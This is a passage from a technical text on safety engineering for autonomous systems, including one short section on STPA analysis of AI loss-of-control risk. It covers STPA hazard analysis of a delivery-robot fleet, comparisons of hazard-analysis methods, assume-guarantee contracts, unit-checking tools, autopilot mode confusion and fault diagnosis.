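Step 3 deals only with actual circumstances, so a proper entry is "The computer applies the brakes during take-off". Adding "because it wrongly registers a landing" would mix the event with one possible cause, and causes belong in step 4.

### Wrong process models

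A controller chooses its commands using a process model, its internal representation of what it controls and of anything else that matters to the decision. In a human controller this is usually called a mental model. Conceptual mismatches tend to appear in the process model, because a controller whose model is wrong can follow its rules correctly and still give a dangerous command. Leveson and Thomas list four ways feedback can leave a process model wrong. The examples come from the delivery fleet.

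| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The feedback is incorrect | A damaged sensor reports 20 m when the obstacle is 10 m away |
| The feedback is correct, but the controller misinterprets or ignores it | Mismatch A: the planner treats a distance from the sensor as a distance from the bumper |
| The feedback arrives late or not at all | A request for help reaches the operator a minute after the vehicle sends it |
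| The necessary feedback does not exist | Mismatch B: no vehicle receives the number of other vehicles waiting for help |

Only the first example requires a part to fail. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) illustrates a wrong process model with a spacecraft whose computer switches off its thrusters in mid-air. The case resembles that of Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. According to Leveson and Thomas, the sensors on its legs also produced a signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not include it, so the software interpreted the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 m above the surface.

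### The delivery fleet in a power cut

Suppose the delivery company starts with two losses: people are injured or killed (L-1), and customers do not get their parcels (L-2). It then defines two hazards:

- **H-1:** A vehicle comes too close to a person or object [L-1].
- **H-2:** A vehicle stands in a traffic lane for more than 5 minutes [L-1, L-2].

Most of the time H-2 injures nobody. But in the worst case an ambulance needs the lane, so L-1 belongs in the brackets.

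The control structure has three levels of controller. The vehicles' motors and brakes, and the street, are below them. The table describes the structure from the top down.

| Controller | Commands it sends down | Feedback it receives | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations manager | Number of operators on each shift | Average waiting time, once a week | Requests arrive independently, so four operators are enough |
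| Remote operators (4) | "Proceed", "pull over", "stay" | Requests for help, camera pictures, vehicle positions | The junction still looks as it does in the picture |
| Vehicle software (200 copies) | Drive, steer, stop | Camera images, speed, distances | An operator will answer within a few minutes |

A request for help counts as feedback, even though it prompts an operator to act. Leveson and Thomas make the same distinction for a pilot who declares an emergency, because air traffic control has to respond but the pilot has no authority over the controllers.

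The numbers in the first column are easy to leave out. Leveson and Thomas recommend grouping similar elements to keep the diagram simple, for example by drawing one box for a whole flight crew. If the company's analysts draw one box for "vehicle" and one for "operator", every request seems to have its own operator, and the diagram no longer shows mismatch B. With the numbers included, two gaps are visible even before step 3. Vehicles get no feedback about the queue, and the manager sees only a weekly average, which might barely change after one terrible afternoon.

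Step 3 produces a list of unsafe control actions (UCAs), including these four:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Given | **UCA-1:** Vehicle software commands a stop in a traffic lane when no operator can answer within 5 minutes | H-2 |
| Not given | **UCA-2:** An operator does not send "proceed" when a vehicle is blocking a junction and its way is clear | H-2 |
| Given too late | **UCA-3:** An operator sends "proceed" after a pedestrian has stepped in front of the vehicle | H-1 |
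| Kept up too long | **UCA-4:** Vehicle software continues to command a stop after the obstruction has gone | H-2 |

In step 4 the analysts ask why UCA-1 might happen. The software commands the stop because its process model includes an operator who will answer soon, and it receives no feedback that could correct this. To complete the scenario, the analysts also have to explain why no operator can answer. The manager put four operators on the shift based on a calculation that treats requests as independent, which has seemed correct on every ordinary day. The analysts therefore look for something that would make requests arrive together, and find that a power cut would.

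The analysis would be useful even if nobody had anticipated a power cut. Reversing UCA-1 gives the constraint that the software must not stop the vehicle in a traffic lane to wait for help when no operator can answer within 5 minutes. This constraint also covers a flood, a faulty software update and a fire alarm that empties the operators' office.

It would be safer for vehicles to leave the traffic lane before asking for help, wherever there is room, than to rely on being sent the length of the queue. Knowing the queue length would help a vehicle with eight requests ahead of it, which would wait 6 minutes and so should pull over to the kerb instead of stopping in the lane. But when the traffic lights fail, the queue is empty, so all 200 vehicles receive the number zero and stop at the same moment. Repeating step 4 on a design that sends the queue length would reveal this fault, because the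 feedback, though correct when the vehicles receive it, is useless a second later.

### What other methods start from

The other common methods of hazard analysis start somewhere else, which affects what they are likely to find. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, describe three of them:

- **Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA)** starts from the lowest-level components. For each one, analysts list the ways it can fail and trace the effects upwards. They often rank the results by multiplying scores for severity, probability and detectability.
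- **Fault tree analysis** starts from one undesirable event. Analysts repeatedly ask what could cause it, and join the causes with AND and OR.
- **HAZOP** starts from the design specification. A team of five or six people looks for deviations from it, using guide words such as "no", "more" and "late".

An FMEA can easily miss an accident in which nothing breaks. Leveson and Thomas describe rental cars in Washington state with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Every car parked on a moving ferry meets that condition, so the device disabled the cars, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. An FMEA of the device would list a dead battery or a faulty motion sensor, but the device was working correctly. The problem would also be hard to score for probability, since it occurs on every crossing.

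A fault tree handles combinations of events better, but its arithmetic can hide a mismatch. On ordinary days each delivery vehicle requests help once every 10 hours, so the chance that it requests help in a given 3-minute period is about 0.5%. If an analyst treats the vehicles as independent and multiplies, the chance that all 200 request help in the same period is about 1 in 10⁴⁶⁰. The analyst has then made the same mistake as the operations team, and the queue seems impossible. Analysts can add a common cause to a fault tree only if they have thought of it.

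HAZOP has a good chance of finding mismatch B, since "more requests than intended" is an obvious deviation to consider. Mismatch A is harder to find because the distance that perception sends does not deviate from perception's specification.

Leveson and Thomas argue that the older methods rely on taking a system apart, which works only if each part behaves the same way alone as it does in the whole. In practice, the older and newer methods differ less than this argument suggests. When Sulaman and colleagues carried out an FMEA, for example, they considered causes such as interface errors and interactions between hardware and software. An analyst who uses FMEA this broadly could find some mismatches, though the analysis must still start from a failure.

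### Studies that compare the methods

Leveson and Thomas write that in all the evaluations they know of, STPA found every causal scenario that the traditional methods found and many more, and took much less time and money. The independent evidence is more mixed.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The groups had two hours per task to list software safety requirements.

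| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA therefore found the most requirements but took the longest, which contradicts the claim about time, at least for beginners. The STPA groups also used nearly all of their two hours, so some may have had more to add. Per hour of work, STPA found about 23% of the requirements and FMEA about 21%.

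These numbers need some caution, since each average comes from only three group reports. "All requirements" means everything the groups found with any of the methods, so a requirement that every group missed does not lower any average. The students were also new to safety analysis, and an experienced FMEA analyst might do much better.

Sulaman and colleagues found less difference, concluding that the two methods "deliver similar analysis results". They carried out an FMEA of a car's forward collision-avoidance system and compared it with an earlier STPA of the same system. Their study was qualitative and covered only one system, but unlike the experiment, it used a real design. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favoured STPA over functional hazard analysis, which examines what happens when each function of a system fails.

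Kaloudi and Li, in *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing emergent misbehavior in autonomous systems*, look at the question closest to the delivery fleet. They imagine a swarm of drones in which false sensor data leads to wrong estimates and then to wrong commands. They rate four methods on seven factors that can contribute to emergent risks, using judgements from the literature:

- **STPA-SafeSec**, a version of STPA that also covers security, does well on interactions between components, on feedback that amplifies a disturbance and on changes over time. It does not handle uncertainty, and it does not consider components that may hide information, such as control software based on a neural network.
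- **FMVEA**, a version of FMEA that includes security weaknesses, considers components only, without their interactions.
- **Bayesian belief networks**, which calculate probabilities from a diagram of causes, handle uncertainty well but have trouble with changes over time.
- **A unified framework for risk and vulnerability** by Terje Aven has similar strengths and weaknesses.

Kaloudi and Li suggest using the methods to complement one another. They did not apply any of them to the swarm, so their ratings are based on reasoning about what each method should find. The point about neural networks seems right, and if so, wrong process models in learned components are hard to find.

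### Several controllers, and people working with machines

In the fleet example the controllers form a simple chain, but often two controllers act on the same thing. Leveson and Thomas note that parallel controllers can respond quickly but may each leave a job to the other, or make assumptions about what the other will do, so they include what a controller believes about other controllers in its process model. Suppose two operators are each handling one vehicle at the same dark junction. Both send "proceed", each expecting the other's vehicle to wait. Each operator sees the street accurately, and either command would be safe on its own. To find this scenario, analysts have to draw the operators separately and ask how each learns what the other has decided.

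A single chain of command would avoid the conflict, but it would slow decisions, and the operators have no time to spare during the power cut.

STPA treats people and programs the same way, which makes it easy to put both in one diagram. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, use another method that looks more closely at what passes between the two. They draw the human and the machine as two loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, mark every point where one loop passes something to the other, and consider how that exchange might fail. They ask about the accuracy, bias, variability, stability, uncertainty and robustness of the machine's output, and whether the person will use it as its designers intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it.

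In one invented example, an AI program recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. The recommendation may change too often or take too long to understand. After this happens several times, the controller may stop reading the recommendations, or may follow them without understanding them. Testing the program alone would not reveal either reaction. A remote operator who has approved a thousand harmless requests might likewise start sending "proceed" after a glance.

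Larwood and colleagues offer the example as an illustration, so it does not show how many problems the method would find in practice. Like FMEA, the method starts from failures, but they are failures of an exchange. It should combine well with STPA, which analysts could use to find the important exchanges before asking the detailed questions about only those.

### Applications to AI systems

Researchers have recently applied STPA to AI for much the same reason that it suits conceptual mismatches. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that each AI in a system might operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still lead to a hazard. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that, although it is hard to interpret what happens inside the most capable general-purpose models, hazards can also come from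 events in the system around them, which analysts can study.

In one example from *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), the safeguards were designed for a less capable model than the one in use, which is very close to a conceptual integration fault. A company might use last year's tests to decide how closely people should supervise a model, then install a new version that can do more without help. The model and the safeguards may both work as intended, but the safeguards are based on outdated assumptions about the model. The paper's safety constraints require safeguards to match or exceed the model's actual capabilities at all times. If they fall behind, the system has to detect this and either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover.

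The method needs some adaptation for learned controllers. *RL-STPA* (2026) deals with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The steps of STPA map clearly onto engineered components in conventional systems, but analysts have to reinterpret them for these programs. Step 4 is probably the hardest, since it is much easier to list the circumstances in which a learned command would be unsafe than to explain why the program would give it.

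*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI system that helps operators understand a gas leak, and presents STPA as a complement to traditional hazard analysis.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* cites a pilot study at Google as evidence that STPA is useful in practice. Two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of an online service and found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good result for a small effort, but the judgement was made in hindsight and concerns one company's service.

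### How much depends on the analysts

STPA gives analysts a list of questions, and the quality of the answers depends on who answers them. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, writes that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient, as they do with most techniques. This need is therefore a weak reason to prefer another method, but a company still has to decide how far to trust a finished analysis. It could ask two teams to analyse the same control structure separately. If their lists of unsafe control actions differ a lot, neither list is likely to be complete.

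Analysts may also find it hard to know when to stop. Leveson and Thomas say that their four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, but the circumstances and causes of those actions are open-ended. Their list of reasons why an aircraft's brake computer might not register a touchdown includes a wet runway, a crosswind, delayed signals and failed sensors, and ends with "Etc." The work also grows quickly. If the delivery fleet has 12 commands, the four types give 48 questions. With two unsafe control actions for each question and five scenarios for each action, the analysts have 480 scenarios to write.

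Defenders of the method have tried to make this more manageable. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for scenarios to guide beginners who get stuck and to help reviewers look for gaps. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) suggests that language models could take over some of the repetitive work and make the results more consistent. Both ideas could help with scenarios that follow a known pattern, but neither can guarantee that anyone will think of an event such as a city-wide power cut.

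STPA does not supply probabilities, which would help a company decide which of the 480 scenarios to deal with first. Leveson and Thomas regard this as an advantage. They argue that people are very bad at estimating the likelihood of unusual events, and that real projects have often dismissed hazards as marginal even when there were reasonable scenarios that could lead to them. The figure of 1 in 10⁴⁶⁰ supports their argument. They suggest ranking results by the losses they could lead to, but this is not much use if most of the scenarios lead to the same loss.

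The problem is harder when the analysts share the designers' misconception. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists flawed assumptions among the causes that STPA can help people anticipate. This is plausible for mismatch B even if every analyst expects prompt help. Leveson and Thomas do not let analysts remove an unsafe control action from the list just because a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may not work in the worst case. The remote operators are a safeguard, so UCA-1 stays on the list even if every analyst trusts them.

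This rule offers less protection against mismatch A. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure does not usually capture physical or geometric relationships, so the 1.2 m between sensor and bumper would not appear in it. The arrow from perception to the planner would be labelled "distance to nearest obstacle". Step 4 prompts the analysts to ask whether the planner might misinterpret correct feedback, but they will answer no if they all assume the distance is measured from the bumper. The analysis therefore needs at least one person from each team, and the arrows should be labelled with the reference points and units from the assumption register.

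## Checking assumptions with contracts and formal models

A computer can do part of the comparison between two teams' assumptions if the entries in the assumption register are precise enough to calculate with. The usual format is the assume-guarantee contract. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues) sets out the theory. *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design* (Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger, 2014) describes the main use of these contracts, which is to let a company hand parts of a design to separate suppliers and still be sure the parts will fit together.

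### How contracts combine

A component's contract is a pair (A, G). The assumption A is a condition on the component's surroundings, and the guarantee G is a condition the component must meet whenever A holds. If the surroundings break A, the component can do anything without breaking its contract. Formally, A and G are sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is a record of how every variable in the system changes during one run.

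The algebra is simpler if G also includes every behaviour outside A, so theorists replace G with "G or not A" and call the result a saturated contract. The requirement on the component does not change.

A contract (A′, G′) **refines** another contract (A, G) for the same job if its assumptions are no stronger and its guarantees are no weaker, which means that A implies A′ and G′ implies G. For example, a planner that works with distance data up to 0.2 s old can replace one that needs data at most 0.1 s old, provided it guarantees the same stopping behaviour.

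**Composition** gives the contract of two components working together. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, state the rule of Benveniste and colleagues for saturated contracts:

- guarantee: G₁ and G₂
- assumption: (A₁ and A₂) or not (G₁ and G₂)

The pair guarantees both G₁ and G₂, because each component meets its own guarantee. The first half of the assumption requires the surroundings to make both A₁ and A₂ true. The second half, "not (G₁ and G₂)", means that the surroundings do not have to provide anything that one component already provides for the other. Suppose the planner assumes that distances arrive at least every 0.3 s, and perception guarantees one every 0.1 s. A run in which no distance arrives for a full second breaks the planner's assumption, but it also breaks perception's guarantee. It therefore falls under the second half, and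 the pair's contract does not require the surroundings to prevent it.

**Compatibility** is a weaker property. Two contracts are compatible if the pair can work in at least one environment. According to *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017), engineers can check compatibility and a related property, consistency, before either component is finished, to find out whether a valid pair could exist.

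### Mismatch A as a contract check

The perception and planning teams might begin with these contracts, in which d is the number that perception sends:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The air is clear | d is the distance to the nearest obstacle |
| Planner | d is the distance to the nearest obstacle | The vehicle stops before it touches the obstacle |

The contract for the whole vehicle assumes clear air and guarantees that the vehicle stops before it touches anything. Perception's guarantee matches the planner's assumption word for word, so clear air is the only assumption the environment still has to meet. The composition of the two contracts refines the contract for the whole vehicle, so the check passes, but the vehicle still hits the obstacle.

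Now suppose that the contracts have to state where a distance starts. Let s be the obstacle's distance from the sensor and b its distance from the bumper. The geometry of the vehicle adds a third statement, s = b + 1.2. Perception guarantees d = s. The planner assumes d ≤ b, because it can safely work with a distance that is too short but not with one that is too long. Together, perception's guarantee and the geometry give

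d = s = b + 1.2 > b.

So perception's guarantee now contradicts the planner's assumption by 1.2 m for every obstacle at every distance. A checking tool could report the collision from the original example, with b = 11.8 m and d = 13.0 m, as a counterexample.

In clear air, the planner's assumption fails whenever there is an obstacle, so by the composition rule the combined contract covers only roads without obstacles. The two contracts are still compatible, because empty roads exist, and a company that checked only compatibility would miss the fault. The refinement check fails, because the whole vehicle is supposed to cope with roads that have obstacles. If the planning team subtracts 1.2 m and changes its assumption to d ≤ b + 1.2, refinement succeeds.

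If the engineers forget to enter the geometry, the check still fails because nothing connects s with b, but the tool cannot calculate the size of the gap. A wrong entry is more dangerous. If somebody copies the geometry of a vehicle whose sensor is on the bumper, the check passes and the collision still happens.

The two versions of the check applied the same logic to the same vehicle and differed only in vocabulary. A contract check can find only differences that the shared vocabulary can express. The theory takes this vocabulary as given. For instance, *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) assumes that somebody has already given two contracts the same set of ports and variables before they are composed. *Pacti* (2023), which describes a software tool for contract calculations, defines variables as "names associated with a concept in our system", but the tool cannot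 check whether two teams associate the same concept with a name. *Fault Modelling in System-of-Systems Contracts* (Andrews, Bryans and colleagues, 2014) aims to prevent this situation, in which every system connected to an interface has its own specification of what the messages mean. It proposes a standard way to write the contracts, which helps only if the writers also settle questions such as where a distance is measured from.

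For mismatch B, a contract helps mainly because the engineers have to write down how many simultaneous requests the operations team can handle. The team's guarantee of help within 5 minutes must assume at most eight. If each of the 200 vehicles guarantees no more than one open request, there could still be 200 at once, so the check fails. As with the control structure, the engineers have to include all 200 vehicles, because a single vehicle's contract would pass.

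### When a component breaks its neighbour's assumption

In mismatch A, the problem passes from perception to the planner, in the same direction as the data, but problems can also pass in the opposite direction. Damera and colleagues describe a simulated warehouse robot whose perception program reports people's positions with an error of at most 0.30 m, but only if the robot turns no faster than 0.8 radians per second while a person is in view. If it turns faster, the camera image and the laser scan no longer line up. The localisation program, which estimates where the robot is, similarly assumes that the robot has not turned faster than 1 radian per second in the 2 seconds before a stop. The controller decides how fast the robot turns, so its developer can make both programs less accurate without changing either one.

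A typical task description for the controller would mention only the mission: drive to the dock within 90 seconds, stay below 0.5 m/s and keep at least 0.40 m away from a worker who crosses the route. To get a complete description, Damera and colleagues calculate the quotient of two contracts. They take the contract for the whole robot and divide it by the combined contract of the components that already exist. The missing component then

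- may assume: A_system and G_neighbours
- must guarantee: G_system and A_neighbours, whenever that assumption holds.

So the controller can rely on its neighbours' guarantees, but it must complete the mission and keep its neighbours' assumptions true. The quotient is the least demanding requirement that ensures a correct system. Damera and colleagues had to make it stricter because the controller cannot observe the worker's true position and must allow for old and inaccurate reports.

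They tested both descriptions on 384 controller designs. The mission-only description admitted 112 designs, and 88 of these broke the requirements for the whole robot when the neighbouring components performed as badly as their contracts allowed. The description based on the quotient admitted 12 designs, all of them safe, but it rejected at least 12 other safe designs, since the mission-only description had admitted 24.

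Testing the controller against ideal stand-ins for its neighbours cannot show that it turns too fast for the localisation program, because an ideal stand-in stays accurate however fast the robot turns. One controller that spun at 1.2 radians per second just before docking passed every such test. In the full simulation it disrupted localisation in all nine runs, and the robot reported success while standing 0.26 m from the dock. Even the reference controller that Damera and colleagues wrote by hand turned too fast at first, and the contract check detected it.

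The method's inventors obtained these results in a simulator, and the results depended on measuring the components first. Before the trials, Damera and colleagues had to correct four of the bounds in the contracts and repair the perception program, so their original contracts did not quite match the robot.

### Units and reference frames in robot code

Few companies write full contracts, but a more modest check works on ordinary program code. A dimension checker treats every quantity as a combination of basic dimensions such as length and time, and applies the rules that physics students learn. A program may multiply or divide any two quantities, but it may add, subtract or compare them only if their dimensions match. In the delivery vehicle's stopping distance,

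speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration),

both terms come out in metres, so the sum is legitimate. If a programmer forgot to multiply the speed by the reaction time, the program would add metres per second to metres. It would still run and produce a number, but a dimension checker would flag the line.

Checking a program for unit errors has usually required labelling every variable with its unit, which is laborious. *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies Without Program Annotations* (Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum, 2017) avoids this by using the standard message types of the Robot Operating System. The units of many fields in these messages are known in advance, so the paper's tool starts from those fields and works out the units of other variables from the calculations in the program. The tool found inconsistencies in 11% of 213 open-source systems, which together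 contained more than 900,000 lines of code. Of its high-confidence reports, 87% were correct.

In *Dimensional Inconsistencies in Code and ROS Messages*, from the same year, Ore and colleagues examined 5.9 million lines of code and found inconsistencies in 211 of 3,484 repositories, or 6%. More than half involved one message type, Twist, which is meant to carry velocities but which developers were using for other things. This misuse is close to a conceptual integration fault, since a program that receives a Twist message can reasonably be expected to treat its contents as a velocity. However, the figures count inconsistencies in code, many of which may never have caused a robot to misbehave.

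Later work suggests that designing the tool to avoid manual labels was the right decision. In *Assessing the Type Annotation Burden*, Ore and colleagues (2018) asked 71 programmers to choose the correct unit for variables in short pieces of code. The programmers chose correctly only 51% of the time, and each correct answer took an average of 136 seconds. A correct suggestion raised the success rate to 73%, but a wrong one reduced it to 28%. People who fill in the "unit" row of a register by reading code will presumably make similar mistakes, so they should ask whoever wrote the code or measure the output.

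A checker that compares only dimensions would have missed the unit error on Mars Climate Orbiter, because pound-force seconds and newton-seconds have the same dimensions. A checker that also tracks the size of each unit could distinguish them within one program. But one team passed the orbiter's numbers to another in a file, and a unit known only inside the program that wrote the file is lost unless the file records it.

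Mismatch A would pass both kinds of checker, since both teams use metres. Detecting it requires a checker for reference frames, the coordinate systems in which a program expresses positions. *PHYSFRAME* (Kate, Chinn and colleagues, 2021) treats the frame as part of a variable's type, so that a program cannot mix a position relative to the sensor with one relative to the vehicle's body without converting it first. Of the 190 inconsistencies it reported in 180 public robot projects, 154 were genuine. To benefit from such a tool, the delivery company would have to send the name of the frame with the obstacle's position, because a bare number such as 13.0 has no frame to check.

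### An autopilot and its pilot

Operators also have conceptual models, and a machine's behaviour can depart from them. Mode confusion occurs when an operator believes that a machine is in one mode while it is in another, and so misjudges what it will do next. Rushby (2002), in *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises*, looks for such cases with model checking, a technique in which a program explores every state that a system can reach. His method has four steps:

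1. Describe the machine as a set of states, with rules for how each event moves it from one state to another.
2. Describe the operator's mental model in the same way, usually with far fewer states.
3. Feed the same events to both descriptions.
4. Let the program search for a sequence of events after which the two disagree about something important.

Rushby's example is the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. In a simulator session, a crew had permission to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain entered this altitude, which armed the autopilot to level off there. As the aircraft got close, the autopilot switched itself into capture mode, which levels the aircraft off gradually, and this switch disarmed it. A moment later the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which put the autopilot back into a steady climb with nothing armed to end it, and the aircraft climbed past 5,000 feet.

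| Event | What the autopilot will do | What the pilot expects |
|---|---|---|
| Captain enters 5,000 feet | Climb, then level off | Climb, then level off |
| Aircraft approaches 5,000 feet | Level off | Level off |
| Captain adjusts the rate of climb | Keep climbing | Climb at the new rate, then level off |

The search found this sequence automatically. Nothing in the autopilot had failed. The pilot's rule that an altitude stays set until the aircraft reaches it was sensible and almost always held. Engineers can remove the disagreement by changing the autopilot, the display or the training.

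The same method would work for the delivery fleet's remote operators. Suppose an operator sends "stay" to a vehicle because firefighters are working in front of it. She expects it to stay until she releases it. But the vehicle's software discards old commands whenever it receives a new route, and the depot sends one a few minutes later. A search over the events "stay", "release" and "new route" would find the problem after two events, "stay" followed by "new route".

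Small models like these are quick to search, but the number of states doubles with every additional yes-or-no variable, and 20 variables give about a million combinations. Finding out what operators believe is harder. Rushby suggests taking the mental model from training materials or human-factors experts, or testing whether the machine behaves consistently. But a training manual describes what operators are supposed to believe, and after a few months at work they may have developed simpler rules. The company could show operators a sequence of events and ask what the vehicle will do next.

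### Alice at the intersection

Formal models can also help engineers work out what caused a failure. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Graebener, Incer and Murray, 2025) presents a case loosely based on the testing of Alice, the California Institute of Technology's entry in a 2007 race for driverless cars. Alice was approaching an intersection where other cars were already waiting. It detected them and braked to give way. The braking tilted the front of the vehicle down, so its laser scanners pointed at the road and no longer detected the cars. When Alice stopped, the scanners swung back up and detected the cars again. The software then treated them as having arrived after Alice, so Alice drove into the intersection.

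Graebener and colleagues write the three main components as contracts:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Visibility is not poor | It reports a car in each position exactly when a car is there |
| Planner | Alice has exactly one place in the queue | Alice keeps its place if no car leaves, and moves up when cars leave |
| Tracker | The roads are not icy | Alice moves exactly when it is first in the queue |

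Their diagnosis starts from the vehicle-level guarantee that failed. The software tool records which component guarantees it used to derive that guarantee, so the engineers need to check only those against the vehicle's logs. If a component broke its guarantee although its assumptions held, that component is at fault. If its assumptions did not hold, the engineers next check the components that should have made them true. For Alice, this process leads to perception, which missed the cars although visibility was good.

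The method checked 50 of the 656 statements in the component contracts, or 7.6%. The share is low mainly because Graebener and colleagues had added 100 irrelevant guarantees to each component to show that the method would ignore them. These account for 600 of the statements over the example's two time steps. The method skipped all or nearly all of them but checked most of the other 56. It needs a log of the components' internal variables, and it cannot detect faults that cancel each other out.

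Perception is to blame because of how the contracts are written, and they could reasonably have been written differently. Graebener and colleagues acknowledge that when a component breaks its guarantee even though its assumptions hold, its contract may have failed to describe the conditions in which it works. Suppose the perception team had added the assumption "the vehicle is not braking hard". Then perception would have kept its contract, as would the tracker, which does not guarantee gentle braking, and no component would be to blame. But engineers who composed the contracts before the test would have noticed that perception needed gentle braking and that no component guaranteed it. The warehouse robot has a similar gap, since nothing in its mission limits how fast it turns.

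The contracts also contain a second, more conceptual problem. Perception can only report a car as "there" or "not there", and it may report "not there" when the car is only temporarily out of view. The planner treats a change from "there" to "not there" as a departure, so if all three cars disappear, it moves Alice from fourth place to first. A third value, such as "hidden", would let the planner hold Alice's place until the view was clear. Nobody could find this mismatch by checking the existing contracts, because they have no way to represent a car that is present but out of sight.

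### Components that learn

Alice's perception contract is easy to write but very hard to satisfy, because no learned detector reports a car if and only if one is there. The contract's guarantee therefore has to be statistical, or the rest of the system has to work without a guarantee.

A statistical guarantee should first specify what its percentage refers to. If a detector finds an obstacle in 99.9% of scans and makes ten scans a second, it misses about 36 times in an hour of driving with an obstacle in view. Scattered misses might be harmless, since the planner can bridge a gap of 0.1 s, but 36 consecutive misses would hide the obstacle for 3.6 s, which would be disastrous. A percentage per scan does not show whether misses cluster in this way, as hard braking caused them to do in Alice.

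The figure itself usually has to come from tests. If N independent runs all succeed, then with confidence 1 − β the probability of failure in one run is at most

1 − β^(1/N).

Damera and colleagues ran their best controller 30 times without a failure, which puts an upper bound of 9.5% on its failure rate at 95% confidence. They would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to lower the bound to 1 in 1,000, and the bound applies only to the mixture of situations in the test. The contract check had marked one controller from the mission-only group as unsafe, but that controller also succeeded in all 30 runs, so it has the same 9.5% bound. When Damera and colleagues searched for conditions in which its neighbours were performing close to the limits of their contracts, it came too close to the worker in 6 of 22 runs, once within 0.14 m.

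Some properties of a trained neural network can be proved, such as that small changes to an input will not change the output. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a 2024 workshop, mentions a regular competition between the tools that produce such proofs. It describes turning results about a single network into guarantees about a whole system as an open problem. Part of the difficulty is that nobody has a formal definition of "pedestrian", so there is no complete statement of correct detection to prove.

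If a component has no useful guarantee, engineers can add another component that needs less from it. Andrews and colleagues describe this for a Bang & Olufsen home audio and video network whose devices elect a leader from among themselves. The election assumes that messages arrive, but the network sometimes drops them, and a device that misses messages may pick a different leader from the rest. Andrews and colleagues record the fault in the network's contract and put a small program between each device and the network. The program acknowledges every message it receives and resends its own messages once if no acknowledgement comes back. Neither the network nor the election software has to change. The repair cannot handle permanent message loss, which looks the same as a device that has been switched off.

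For a driverless vehicle, the extra component could be a simple brake program that stops the vehicle whenever the laser scanner detects anything solid within stopping distance, regardless of how the neural network classifies it. Such a program is small enough to verify thoroughly. But it also depends on the point from which distances are measured, so mismatch A could move into the brake program. It may also make the vehicle stop for every drifting plastic bag. Farrell and colleagues warn more generally that engineers who limit autonomy badly can end up with a system that is safe only because it is no longer really autonomous.

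### Verifying a robot in parts

Several proposals from 2026 would use contracts to connect different kinds of evidence. Farrell and colleagues describe a modular approach in which each part of a robot gets an assumption and a guarantee in a common logical language. Engineers can then verify each part with whatever technique suits it, such as a proof for the planner and tests for the vision system. *IDDMBSE* (2026) proposes a similar approach, VERITAS, in which proofs, experiments and runtime monitors all refer to one shared model of the system. In *Trust by design* (2026), Fettke and Reisig aim to derive a system's properties from those of its components. They present a case study but leave the full theory to future work.

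Some practical experience supports combining techniques. In one of the workshop's case studies, engineers wrote 20 formal requirements for a robot arm that grasps debris in space. They proved some properties in advance and monitored others while the robot was running. The monitors detected faults that the engineers had deliberately introduced. Trials on physical hardware also revealed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

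Farrell and colleagues ask how engineers who use different techniques on different parts can know that they "are verifying the same property", a question that applies to all of these proposals. A proof might show that the planner stops for every obstacle, while tests show that the vision system recognises 99% of obstacles. If the proof counts a cardboard box as an obstacle and the test pictures contain only people and vehicles, the two results cannot be combined into a claim about the robot. The shared contracts therefore have to define "obstacle" for both the proof and the choice of test pictures. In the workshop's roadmap, specification languages designed for such component contracts are still 10 to 20 years away.

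## Testing the integrated system for interaction failures

Engineers can compare contracts only on points that somebody has written down, so some mismatches will go unnoticed until the components run together. Component tests do not reveal these mismatches, because each component meets its own specification. Mismatch A, for example, will not show up in tests of perception or the planner alone, however often engineers run them.

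A component may also behave differently inside the system than it does when tested alone. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) explains that modules in the driving systems Apollo and Autoware select their behaviour while running, depending on the driving situation, such as following a lane or crossing an intersection. Someone who tests one module alone has to supply this situation, and may never try the change of situation that causes trouble on the road.

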